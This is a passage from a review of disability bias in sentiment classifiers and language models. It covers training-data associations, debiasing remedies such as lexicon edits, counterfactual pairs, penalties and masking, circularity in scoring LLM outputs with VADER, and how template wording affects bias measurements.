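| homeless | 12.2 | help | 9.7 |
| guns | 8.4 | treatment | 9.6 |
| gun | 7.9 | care | 7.6 |
| drugs | 6.2 | medication | 6.2 |
| homelessness | 5.5 | diagnosis | 4.7 |

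Hutchinson and colleagues emphasise homelessness, gun violence and addiction, and report that social words had the second-highest average score of their five categories, after names for the condition. That ranking depends on the word "homeless", without which the social average drops from 6.5 to 5.8, equal to the treatment average and below the 6.2 for general phrases about people, such as "individuals".

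The scores are also somewhat too high, because the calculation counts repeated comments as new evidence. Each toxic comment about mental illness appears 3.7 times on average, which could inflate a score by a factor of up to 1.9 (the square root of 3.7). Even after dividing by 1.9, "homeless" would score 6.3 and "firearms", the lowest-scoring of the ten published social words, would stay above 1.96, so the associations are real, at least in these comments.

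### From comments to sentiment models

Hutchinson and colleagues say only that such associations "may be contributing" to the bias they measured. Their caution is justified, because the comments have toxicity labels rather than sentiment labels, and Google has not said what text it trained its sentiment model on. The corpus and sentiment results also don't match well. Recommended phrases for mental illness lowered Google's sentiment score by only 0.03, less than "a person without a disability" did. The drops were larger for Down's syndrome and mobility, but the corpus analysis could not cover those conditions.

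The surrounding words also vary between collections of text. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* lists the words most associated with a set of texts about disability in general. They include "accessibility", "inclusion" and "proud" as well as "alone" and "struggling", but the top of the list has no words for guns, drugs or homelessness. A model trained mainly on such text might learn quite different associations.

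The most direct evidence would be a count of disability words in a sentiment training set, split by label. No such count seems to have been published for the film reviews in SST-2 or IMDB, although both datasets are public. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar analysis of topics in restaurant, film and shoe reviews, though none of the topics concerned disability. Most had a fair balance of positive and negative labels, but "food", "music" and "style" did not.

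The result of a count is hard to guess, because "blind" may appear in complaints about a blind date that goes nowhere, and "deaf" in praise for an actor. IMDB's 50,000 reviews are half positive and half negative, so about half the reviews containing a word unrelated to sentiment should be positive. For a word found in 100 reviews, a positive share of 40% to 60% would be consistent with chance. A skewed count would show that the classifier could have learned the bias from the reviews. To show that it did, a researcher would have to change the reviews and retrain the classifier, as Díaz and colleagues did for "old" and "young".

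### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Díaz and colleagues greatly reduced the age effect by removing tweets that contained the two words. Models such as DistilBERT are harder to correct because they are trained on books and Wikipedia before they are trained on any labelled reviews.

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tested this for gender, using film reviews. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models, including DistilBERT, on IMDB reviews. Some versions were trained on the original text, some on reviews without gendered words, and some on a male and a female version of every review. They then compared the classifiers' scores for male and female versions of the test reviews. Of the 63 classifiers, 57 had a significant gender bias, 41 favouring the male versions and 16 the female.

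Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias comes from the pretrained models, since changing the reviews had no considerable effect. However, all five unbiased classifiers they name were trained on paired male and female reviews, so the pairs may have helped a little.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for toxicity detection and for guessing people's occupations. For toxicity, a 10% increase in the share of toxic mentions of a group was associated with a 6.3% increase in false alarms about that group, while a large increase in the pretrained model's own negative associations was associated with an increase of only 3.7%. But deleting the identity words from the fine-tuning comments reduced bias only in models without pretraining. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports the same pattern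 for BERT.

These results are compatible if a pretrained model can learn about a word from the words that often appear near it. Deleting every "deaf" from a set of reviews leaves "sign language" and "hearing aid", which the model already connects with deafness. So if deleting words fails to remove a bias, that is only weak evidence that the bias came from pretraining. None of these experiments reports results for disability, so we still don't know why DistilBERT gives low scores to "deaf" and "blind".

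### Editing the word list

For TextBlob and VADER, the remedy is to change the lexicon entries, which requires no training. TextBlob averages three senses of "blind", each with a value of -0.5. Setting only the sense "unable to see" to zero raises the word's value to -0.33, and deleting that sense leaves it at -0.5. To remove the penalty, an editor has to change all three senses, but TextBlob then also stops treating "blind" as negative in "blind obedience".

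Deleting an entry is also safer than setting it to zero, because TextBlob still counts a zero in its average, which would reduce the effect of any praise or complaint elsewhere in the sentence. In VADER, both edits give the same compound score.

Diagnoses made of ordinary words are harder to correct. If an editor removes "deficit" and "disorder" from VADER's lexicon so that "attention deficit disorder" scores zero, VADER will also miss the complaint in "The office was in complete disorder". Treating the whole diagnosis as one unit would avoid this. Removing "depression" would also make VADER miss the misery in some sentences that report it.

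No available study seems to have compared a classifier's scores for disability terms and its accuracy before and after such an edit. Overall accuracy would probably change very little, because few texts contain these terms. A better test would measure accuracy on texts that do contain them.

### Balancing the training text

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct their toxicity model by adding harmless examples to its training data. They added 4,620 passages containing the most skewed identity words from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring each word's share of toxic texts down to the overall average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because short comments were more often toxic.

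The total variation in false alarms between identity words then fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages increased it by 5%, so extra data alone did not cause the drop. Accuracy, measured by AUC (the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one), hardly changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959. The test included "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed", but the published totals combine them with about fifty other terms.

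The method doesn't transfer easily to sentiment. An encyclopaedia passage about deafness is a good example of non-toxic text, but it is not a positive review, and SST-2 has no neutral label for it. A researcher training a two-label classifier would need equal numbers of positive and negative opinions that contain the word.

Balancing single words may not be enough either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) gives a toy sentiment dataset in which each word appears equally often with both labels, but pairs of words don't. A model can then learn the pairs. For example, "blind" could appear equally often in positive and negative texts while "blind person" still appeared mostly in negative ones.

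A dataset built to reduce bias may also contain too little about disability. In BITS, Venkit and colleagues found that everyday disability terms still raised the scores of a toxicity model trained on Jigsaw's data for reducing bias. Hutchinson and colleagues found fewer than 100 comments in the same data for each type of disability other than mental illness, and this shortage may partly explain the higher scores.

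### Adding counterfactual pairs

A researcher can also add training data without finding new text, by copying an existing example, changing the identity word and keeping the label. Lohia tested this on IMDB reviews and reported results for disability separately. Lohia trained a small neural network on the original reviews, then swapped words in them and collected the altered versions that the network labelled differently. Lohia gave each of these the label of its original and retrained the network on the original and collected reviews together.

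The table shows the flip rate, which is the share of test reviews that had at least one altered version with a different label.

| Words swapped | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| one or several together | 4.5% | 2.47% | 2.0% |

With single swaps, the drop in flipped reviews was a tenth of the drop in accuracy. The test set had at most 10,000 reviews, so at most about 20 fewer flipped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With several swaps, the model got roughly one more review wrong for each one that stopped flipping.

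The list of swaps makes even these figures hard to interpret. It includes reasonable pairs such as "blind" and "sighted", but also pairs that a sentiment classifier ought to distinguish, such as "depression" and "cheerfulness", "loser" and "winner", and "problems" and "solutions". Of the 34 words on the list, 16 also appear among Hutchinson and colleagues' treatment and social words, including "help", "therapy", "homeless" and "police". Lohia cites their study as the background to the list, and evidently mistook words that accompany mental illness for words that refer to disability. Part of the loss of accuracy may come from training the network to treat "loser" and "winner" as equivalent when it rates a film.

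A rerun with only true disability terms would be a much better test. It could also borrow an idea from *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing* (2025), which trains a classifier on images and text. The paper adds training examples that change the sentiment but keep most of the other words, along with examples that keep the sentiment in a changed context. With the first kind, "My deaf neighbour threw a wonderful party" could become "My deaf neighbour threw a dreadful party", so "deaf" would appear with both positive and negative labels and nobody would have to find an opposite for it. The method uses three labels, including neutral, and its published description covers sentiment in general, not disability.

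### Penalising score differences

Garg and colleagues compared counterfactual pairs with two stronger remedies on toxicity. One adds a penalty for score differences between paired sentences to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average |g(x) - g(x')|.

Here x is a training sentence, x' is the same sentence with another identity word, and g is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability. λ sets the strength of the penalty, so a pair whose raw scores differ by 0.4 has a penalty of 0.4 with λ = 1 and 2.0 with λ = 5. The other remedy, masking, replaces every identity word on a list with the same marker.

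The gap in the table is the average difference in toxicity score when one identity word replaces another in a short, harmless comment. The researchers used 35 of their 50 terms in training and set aside 12 single words for a second test.

| Remedy | Gap, training words | Gap, held-out words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
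| counterfactual pairs | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The penalty nearly removed the gap for the words used in training but reduced it by only about a sixth for the others. A sentiment model trained this way on the BITS terms would therefore do well on BITS but might still rate sentences containing "paraplegic" as more negative, so a fair test needs disability words not used in training.

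Overall accuracy did not suffer; every version had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. But among comments with identity words, the model with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, the identity word was part of the attack, so replacing it with another word should have changed the score.

Similar cases occur in sentiment classification. Penalizing a model for scoring "I have depression" and "I have red hair" differently would teach it to ignore the first writer's distress. Garg and colleagues took their terms from Dixon and colleagues' list, which includes "blind" and "deaf", but they report no separate results for those two words. The penalty's effect on disability terms in a sentiment classifier is untested.

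### Masking identity terms

Masking eliminates the gap between listed words because the model receives the same input for each, but this isn't enough. In the table, masking lowered the score for "Some people are gay" from 0.98 to 0.61 and raised the score for "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.61, because the model had learned to associate the marker itself with toxicity. Similarly, a sentiment tool that masked "blind" and "deaf" would score them equally but could still score both far below "tall".

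Masking identity words during fine-tuning also leaves in place the words that tend to appear with them. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, therefore masked those words too. They calculated how much more often each word appeared with an identity word than chance would predict, and masked every word above a threshold.

On template sentences, masking only the identity words raised BERT's average false positive rate for toxicity from 7.3% to 7.7%. Also masking the words that accompany them reduced the rate to 1.8%, and accuracy rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. On real comments, the rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, and accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.1%. The list of identities includes disability, but Panda and colleagues give no separate figures for it.

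This remedy is riskier for sentiment classification. The words that often appear with "depression" may include "hopeless" and "miserable", which a sentiment classifier needs to recognise unhappy text. Those that appear with "deaf" are more likely to be words such as "hearing", which it does not need. A single threshold for all disability terms could therefore worsen the scores for some conditions while improving them for others.

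All the retraining methods need access to the model, which customers of a commercial service usually lack. Without it, customers can only change the text before they send it, for example by replacing "my blind neighbour" with "my neighbour". Remedies for newer models are at an early stage. *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark of disability bias in large language models, lists fine-tuning on fairer data and explicit debiasing as future work.

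## Sentiment scores for text that language models write about disability

Some studies use sentiment tools to test language models, whereas the studies described so far test the tools themselves on sentences that researchers supply. The model writes text about disability, VADER or Google's service scores it, and researchers treat a low score as evidence that the model is biased. That inference fails if the tool itself gives text a lower score because it contains disability words.

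### The circularity problem

Suppose a model gives a student some advice and then gives a blind student the same advice, adding only the word "blind". VADER probably gives "blind" a value of about -1.7, so the second answer scores lower even though the model treated both students alike. A researcher who attributed the lower score to bias in the model would be mistaken, because the difference comes from VADER's word list.

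The effect of mentioning "blind" depends on the rest of the answer, because VADER's formula flattens as the total of the word scores grows. The table shows the effect when the other scored words add up to 5, 10 or 40.

| Total of the other words | Score without "blind" | One mention | Three mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.791 | 0.649 | -0.026 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.785 |
| 40 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

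Three mentions of disability lower a short, friendly answer's sentiment score to neutral but barely change the score of a long, enthusiastic one. The bias therefore affects short completions most.

The difference between an answer about disability (D) and a neutral answer (N) has two parts. If D* is the first answer with the disability words taken out, then

score(D) - score(N) = [score(D) - score(D*)] + [score(D*) - score(N)].

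The first bracket is how much the disability words themselves change the tool's score, and the second depends on the rest of what the model wrote. A study that scores whole answers reports only their sum. Because the first bracket is usually negative, circularity can create or exaggerate a finding that a model writes negatively about disability, but it cannot explain a finding that the model writes too positively.

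In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how a country, occupation or name in a prompt affected the sentiment of the text that followed. They compared three sentiment tools in case one was biased: Google's service, a classifier based on BERT, and a tool that only counted positive and negative opinion words. The word list for the third tool contained none of the countries, occupations or names under test. This tool was less accurate, scoring 69.6% on a standard set of film-review sentences against 92.7% for the BERT classifier. It also agreed less well with human ratings of the generated text (a correlation of 0.67, against 0.79 for the BERT classifier and 0.75 for Google's service).

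Before using that tool to study disability, a researcher would have to check its opinion list and remove any words such as "disorder", "depression" or "blind". Opinion lists may well include these words, though they rarely include "baker" or "Iceland".

### BERT's completions, scored in a neutral sentence

In 2020, Hutchinson and colleagues avoided most of the problem by scoring the model's words in a sentence that did not mention disability. They gave BERT unfinished sentences such as "A deaf person is ___" and took its ten most likely words for the blank. They then put each word into "A person is ___" and scored the resulting sentence with Google's sentiment model. If BERT predicted "banned", for example, Google's model scored "A person is banned".

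The team used their 22 recommended disability phrases and "a person without a disability". Each phrase appeared in seven versions, with "person" replaced by "sibling", "parent", "friend" and so on, and produced about 70 predicted words in total. The table gives the share of these words that scored below zero.

| Category | Phrases | Share of negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 3 | 0.35 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1 | 0.34 |
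| Short stature | 2 | 0.34 |
| Sight | 1 | 0.29 |
| Hearing | 2 | 0.28 |
| Physical | 3 | 0.23 |
| Unspecified | 1 | 0.20 |
| Chronic illness | 1 | 0.19 |
| Mental health | 4 | 0.19 |
| No disability | 1 | 0.18 |
| Epilepsy | 1 | 0.16 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 0.14 |
| Down's syndrome | 1 | 0.09 |

Nine of the twelve disability categories had a larger share than "a person without a disability", though chronic illness and mental health were only 0.01 above it. Some of these shares come from small counts. Sight and "no disability" differ by about 8 words out of 70, and the words are not independent, since BERT is likely to predict similar words for "my blind sibling" and "my blind parent". The result for mobility is more reliable because it combines three phrases and the gap is larger.

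The results for Down's syndrome show why the neutral sentence matters. In the Reddit comments, "a person with Down's syndrome" caused the largest drop in score of any recommended category. If the team had left the phrase in BERT's completed sentences, Google's penalty for it would probably have made BERT look biased. With the phrase removed, BERT's words for Down's syndrome were the least negative of all.

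The method still relies on Google's sentiment scores for the predicted words, and some of these scores are odd. The words scored as negative include "reported" and "not", and "not" leaves the sentence unfinished. BERT could also fill the blank with a disability word, which would bring back the original problem.

A negative word need not express a negative view of the person. The negative word BERT predicted most often, by far, was "punished", which it predicted for 29.2% of the sentences with disability phrases, followed by "forbidden" (9.3%). "A deaf person is punished" could come from a text that objects to the punishment. For this reason, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, introduced a separate measure called regard, the attitude a text shows towards a group. They had people label generated text for both regard and sentiment. The BERT experiment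 measured only sentiment, so it shows that BERT associated many disability phrases with unpleasant events or states, but not that its predictions expressed contempt for disabled people.

### Word vectors, BERT and GPT-2

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022), in *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities*, also tried to remove disability words before scoring. They tested 11 sets of word embeddings and two language models, BERT and GPT-2, and used VADER for the scores.

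For the embeddings, they adapted the method that produced "older" and "younger" adjectives in the study of age bias. They started with ten common adjectives and shifted each one's vector towards disability or away from it. In one set, "good" + "disabled" - "non-disabled" gave "bad", and the reverse gave "great". They put the resulting adjectives into templates such as "I met a ___ person". For comparison, they also used the nearest neighbours of the original, unshifted adjectives.

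Averaged over the 11 sets, the shift towards disability lowered VADER's score by 0.09, and the shift in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.07. Only about 0.02 of the drop was therefore specific to disability. The rest probably comes from moving away from adjectives such as "good" and "great" in any direction, since most other adjectives are less positive.

If the published total of 15,360 sentences is correct, the comparison group had only 20 adjectives, while each of the other groups had 630. Venkit and colleagues report in their abstract that they found significant bias in every model, but their results show no significant drop for two of the embedding sets. Their tests compare each group with the unshifted adjectives, but the comparison that matters here is between the groups.

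The results for BERT and GPT-2 look stronger. The models completed sentences such as "The deafblind man has ___", which contained one of 21 disability terms, one of three terms for non-disabled people, or no term. Venkit and colleagues write that they removed the term and scored the sentiment of the rest of the sentence. In both models, sentences with a disability term scored 0.06 lower than sentences with no term, and sentences with a term for non-disabled people scored 0.01 higher.

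If the terms really were gone, this would be good evidence of bias in the models. But the scores for separate groups of terms cast doubt on whether they were gone. The groups follow categories from the US census.

| Group | Terms | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going outside the home | Alzheimer's disease, depressive disorder, psychosis | -0.21 | -0.22 |
| Self-care | visually challenged, quadriplegic, congenital disorder | -0.14 | -0.14 |
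| Employment | intellectually disabled, chronic illness, dyslexia | -0.02 | -0.04 |
| Physical | physically challenged, epilepsy, cerebral palsy | -0.03 | -0.02 |
| Mental | mental handicapped, ADHD, autism | -0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sensory | visually impaired, blindness, deafblind | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the effect comes from two groups, the only two with a term containing "disorder". VADER seems to score that word negatively, judging by its low score for "attention deficit disorder". If "disorder" has a value of -1.7 and was still in the text VADER scored, "congenital disorder" would score -0.40 in an otherwise unscored sentence, and its group of three would average -0.13. If "depressive" has the same value, "depressive disorder" would score -0.66 and its group would average -0.22. The published figures are almost the same.

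Two quite different models also have nearly identical results, which is suspicious because they share the list of terms and VADER. Some of the disability words may have stayed in the scored text by mistake. If VADER lists "illness", though, "chronic illness" should also have lowered its group's average, which counts against this explanation. Both models may instead write grimmer endings after "psychosis" and "Alzheimer's disease". The scored sentences would show which explanation is right, but the paper does not include them.

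Its best-known example is weak evidence. BERT completed "a man has" with "changed" and "a deafblind man has" with "died", but "deafblind" belongs to the sensory group, where the average effect was zero.

Some of the test sentences are also ungrammatical, because 13 of the 21 disability terms are nouns, which gives sentences such as "The dyslexia woman has ___". All three terms for non-disabled people are adjectives, so a model might respond differently to the two sets because only one contains grammatical errors.

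### AccessEval and whole answers

Newer models write paragraphs of advice, and it is harder to separate this advice from the disability it concerns. *AccessEval* compares answers from 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers wrote 234 neutral questions with GPT-4o's help and made nine disability versions of each, 2,106 in all. For example, one neutral question is about how parents can support children's education at home, and its counterpart is the same question about "children with vision impairments".

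The team scored each answer with VADER and counted how often the answer to the disability question scored at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral one. These are the averages over the 21 models.

| Disability in the question | Share of answers that scored lower |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 67.4% |
| Mobility | 61.6% |
| Speech | 60.1% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 55.7% |
| Neurological | 55.0% |
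| Vision | 51.5% |
| Genetic and developmental | 51.4% |
| Learning | 49.3% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 43.7% |

The shares for individual models ranged from 50.0% for Phi-4 to 61.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The shares varied more by the subject of the question and were 47.4% for finance and 65.6% for hospitality.

The text accompanying the table describes answers about hearing as "over 67% more negative in sentiment", but the figure is the share of answer pairs in which the score dropped. A pair scoring 0.95 and 0.90 counts as a drop, although both answers are very positive. The team found that the differences were statistically significant, but the shares do not show how large they were.

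A share near 50% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to two neutral questions on slightly different subjects would get different scores, and if neither subject had an advantage, the second would score lower up to half the time. The 5% threshold should push that share below half, so 67% for hearing is very unlikely to be chance. But for mental health, where the share is 43.7%, just as many answers may have improved. A control question about left-handed children or children who live abroad, for example, would show how often scores drop when a question merely becomes more specific.

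A smaller flaw is that the formula can count an improvement as a drop when the neutral answer has a negative score, because 5% of that score is also negative. For example, if the neutral answer scores -0.60 and the disability answer scores -0.58, the pair counts against the model. This won't matter much if few answers score below zero.

The scores may be circular, because the researchers passed whole answers to VADER and describe no step that removes disability words. An answer about hearing will often contain "hearing loss", which lowered VADER's score in the BITS tests. Useful advice may add more negative words. For example, the researchers give flashing lights for alarms as an example of suitable technology for deaf people, and a list of emotional words may well count "alarm" as negative.

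Even so, circularity probably cannot explain all the results. The ranking of disabilities doesn't follow the wording of the questions. Those about learning and mental health contain "disorders" but had the lowest shares, while those about hearing and mobility say "impairments". The effect is also smaller in longer answers. If an answer's other scored words add up to 40, a model would have to write "blind" 17 times to lower the score by 5%. If they add up to 10, two mentions would be enough. The published results do not give the typical score of an answer, so readers cannot tell which case is more common.

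The researchers could answer the question by deleting the disability words from the stored answers and scoring them again. If the share for hearing stayed near 67%, the difference would come from other words in the answers. Even then, a lower score might only mean that the advice mentioned more obstacles, which a disabled reader could find helpful.

*AccessEval* also uses a regard classifier and a language model that grades the quality of each answer. Because the regard classifier is a trained model, it could have the same bias against disability words as a sentiment tool. Using the quality grades, the team found more concrete failures, such as advice to give deaf students textbooks that work with screen readers, which read text aloud. Such errors are better evidence of poor service than a drop in VADER's score because anyone can check them.

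### Text that is too positive

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral each wrote 360 social media posts in the voice of a person with a disability. The prompts named blindness, deafness, autism, cerebral palsy or depression, or just "a disability". VADER rated 99.7% of GPT-4o mini's posts and 96.4% of Gemini's as positive, but it rated just over half of real Reddit posts by disabled people as negative. VADER's penalty on disability words could not have caused the models' high ratings, because any penalty on "blind" or "depression" would have made their posts look less positive. The true gap in tone may therefore be even larger for some conditions.

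Part of the gap in sentiment between the models' posts and the Reddit posts may come from the type of post. The prompts asked for posts in which the writer introduces themselves, and people tend to be cheerful in introductions, whereas Reddit users often write because something has gone wrong. The models also wrote almost entirely positive posts when the prompt mentioned no disability, so the excess cheerfulness was not specific to disabled people.

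To look for finer differences, the researchers used a word list called EmoLex to count words linked to eight emotions. For all three models, the posts in a disabled person's voice had more words for sadness and fewer for joy. They concluded that the models associate disability with more negative emotions, despite the posts' cheerful tone.

The same circularity affects these scores. The researchers also list the words that best distinguish the two sets of posts, keeping only those that EmoLex links to an emotion. The list includes "disability", "blindness", "palsy", "impairment" and "depression". A model asked to write as a person with blindness can hardly avoid that word, and each use adds to the emotion count. Some of the extra sadness may therefore come from the names of the conditions in the prompts. Recounting without those names would show how much remains.

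The most recent evidence concerns health. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests explanations that language models write for people who have received an unfavourable automated decision. The researchers scored these texts with a list of positive and negative opinion words, using

net sentiment = (positive words - negative words) / (positive words + negative words).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote the most positive explanations, averaging 0.41 and 0.40. In a dataset about students, those in poor health received more negative explanations when the model had information about their health. But a model given the phrase "poor health" may repeat it, and an opinion word list would probably count "poor" as negative. In an explanation with seven positive and three negative words, one extra "poor" lowers the net sentiment from 0.40 to 0.27. The student result is a reason to run the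 same test with disability phrases, removing those phrases before scoring.

### Large language models as sentiment classifiers

As of December 2026, no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a large language model as a sentiment classifier with disability phrases. *AccessEval* and *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* test models' writing, which is a separate ability from classifying sentiment. A model could write warmly about blind people and still label "My neighbour is a blind person" as negative, or the reverse.

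The closest test is Wang and Song's hate speech experiment, which found no clear gap for disabled people. But hate speech classifiers detect hostility, and a sentence about a blind neighbour could contain none and still get a lower sentiment score.

The choice of labels can matter a lot when a large language model is the classifier, because it can give an answer outside them, whereas DistilBERT has to choose one of its two labels. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) tested language models on a related task, asking whether a text was for or against a politician or policy and allowing only those two answers. On a large set of posts about US politicians, Llama gave neither answer 61% of the time and Mistral 22%, while a GPT model nearly always gave one of the two.

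Missing answers could hide a bias in a disability probe. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 control sentences positive and 40 negative. With a disability phrase added to the same sentences, it labels 30 positive and 20 negative, and gives no usable answer for the other 50. If the researcher drops those 50, both sets are 60% positive and the model appears to treat them equally, even though it gave no usable answer for half the sentences with the phrase. A study should therefore count unusable answers separately and include "neutral" among the labels.

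The wording of the prompt also determines what the model measures. "My blind neighbour lost his job" describes a bad event but expresses no dislike of the neighbour. A model may reasonably label it "negative" if the prompt asks for the sentiment of the sentence, and "neutral" if the prompt asks how the writer feels about the neighbour. A probe would have to use the same prompt for every version of a sentence, and then repeat the test with other prompts to see whether the score difference persists.

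Labels alone would miss small effects, so researchers need the model's probability for each label. If a service doesn't return these probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

Until someone runs such a test, replacing VADER with a language model does not solve the circularity problem. *AccessEval*'s quality grader agreed well with human graders on relevance, completeness and accuracy (a correlation of 0.84), but that does not guarantee that a model will rate the sentiment of "deaf" and "tall" alike.

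## Experiments that test the probes themselves

A score difference depends on the probe as well as the model. To measure the probe's effect, some researchers keep the model fixed and vary the sentence wording, the comparison phrase, or the formula that summarizes the scores. Most of these experiments concern gender. One large comparison of fairness measures included disability, and its sentiment classifiers' scores changed more for disability phrases than for phrases about any other kind of identity.

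### Rewording the templates

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took seven templates with emotion words from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and reworded them in 40 ways. They changed the tense, punctuation or word order, or swapped in synonyms, and kept the versions that most of a small group of experts accepted. For example, "The situation makes my son feel angry" became "My son is feeling angry due to the situation". They used the same classifier for every version, a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on tweets. For each template, they tested whether sentences about men and women got different scores.

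The classifier gave men significantly higher scores with six of the seven original templates and showed no significant difference with the seventh. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the result from that of their original template. Nine removed a significant difference, three introduced one, and one reversed its direction.

This makes a single template look unreliable, but the overall pattern is steadier than "13 out of 40" suggests. Men scored significantly higher in 28 of the rewordings and women in only one. Two templates with almost the same results, such as p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, can also fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Some rewordings changed the meaning. "My son feels angry" describes a mood, while its counterpart "My son is dealing with a vexing situation" describes an event.

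The sentiment test covered only gender. In a separate test, Seshadri and colleagues had RoBERTa fill in a blank and measured the share of positive traits it associated more with men than with women. The share was 22% for "___ is kind" and similar sentences, 67% when "was" replaced "is", and 6% with "can be described as". They also reworded five toxicity templates in 43 ways. A measure of how unevenly the model missed toxic comments about different groups rose by 127%, while the corresponding measure for false alarms fell by 25%. Neither figure is specific to disability.

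Newer models are sensitive to wording too. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight language models the same bias questions in five equivalent wordings. The gap between a model's highest and lowest bias score ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 14 for LLaMA-3 70B. Some of this variation was chance. On average, 10.5% of the results changed across three wordings, but 6.3% changed when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times. GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest bias score with every wording, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked between third and sixth, depending on the wording.

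Rewording a prompt can also change whether a model answers. In a test of geographic bias, *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate the intelligence of people at various map coordinates. The model refused 10% of requests with the original prompt and 61% when the rating scale was reversed.

Rewording a question can change its meaning. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) compared three versions of a prompt and found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.47 between the answers. But one version asked how many people hold a view and another asked how often it comes up in discussion, which can differ. The comparison also used only 15 items, too few to distinguish any of these correlations clearly from zero.

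### Natural sentences in place of templates

Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, compared 17 templates with Wikipedia sentences about professions. They gave each unfinished sentence to four sizes of GPT-2 and measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The gap averaged 0.14 to 0.18 with templates such as "The metalsmith said that", and 0.04 to 0.06 with the Wikipedia sentences. The experiment covered gender and occupation, not disability, but Venkit and colleagues cite it as a reason for testing disability terms in social media posts as well as in BITS.

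The researchers then replaced the profession with "person". In the templates, between 56% and 77% of the gap remained, so most of it had little to do with the profession. In the natural sentences, the remaining gap ranged from about half the original to more than all of it, so they were no better at isolating the profession. This may be partly because they still described the job, as in "a person who crafts objects from silver".

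A disability probe avoids part of this problem by subtracting the score of a comparison sentence, which removes whatever the template contributes to both scores. Subtraction does not help when the template changes the effect of the disability phrase.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) suggests that templates tend to exaggerate differences between groups. It measured how far apart sentences about two groups lie in a model's internal representations. Paraphrasing the templates reduced the separation between age groups in GPT-2 Small from 18.8 to 7.6, and between genders in Qwen2.5-7B from 8.3 to 2.8, but the groups remained almost perfectly distinguishable. Internal separation is not a sentiment score, so these reductions cannot be applied directly to the BITS results, but they show that rewording templates can make a measured difference much smaller without eliminating it.

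### Pairs that do not match

A probe can also fail because the two sentences in a pair differ in more than the identity they mention. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four bias benchmarks. According to a summary by Seshadri and colleagues, the benchmarks contained unstated assumptions, ambiguities and inconsistencies, and it was often unclear what they measured. One, CrowS-Pairs, includes disability among its nine categories. All four test language models or systems that work out who a pronoun refers to, rather than sentiment classifiers.

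*Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services that includes disability, requires that the two phrases in a fair pair have the same or a neutral meaning and that neither interact with the rest of the sentence in a special way. The researchers wrote 34 neutral pairs of terms and used simple sentences to meet these conditions.

Several disability templates fail the second condition. "My blind neighbour has a butterfly garden" may make a reader wonder how the neighbour enjoys the butterflies, but "my tall neighbour" doesn't. "They are parents of a deaf child" mentions something that affects family life, while "They are parents of a tall child" is merely odd. A difference in scores within either pair could come from how the descriptor interacts with the rest of the sentence. Keeping templates short makes such problems easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

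### Twenty-two ways to measure the same scores

After the tool scores the sentences, the researcher must summarize the scores. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and fitted 22 fairness measures into one framework. They applied the measures that can handle more than two groups to two RoBERTa sentiment classifiers, one with a neutral class and one without.

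One study tested seven attributes with 60 templates each, split equally among positive, neutral and negative. The disability phrases fell into 13 groups taken from Hutchinson and colleagues' study, including one for people without a disability. Disability affected the classifiers most and nationality least. But many of the measures compare all 13 groups, so a high value can come from differences between disabilities as well as from a general penalty for mentioning a disability.

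Whether a classifier appeared biased sometimes depended on which type of error was measured. For the gender group "cis", the classifier without a neutral class missed positive sentences at a clearly different rate than it did overall, but the rate at which it wrongly rated negative sentences as positive did not clearly differ. A disability study that measured only the second type of error could overlook a classifier that fails to recognize praise for blind people as positive.

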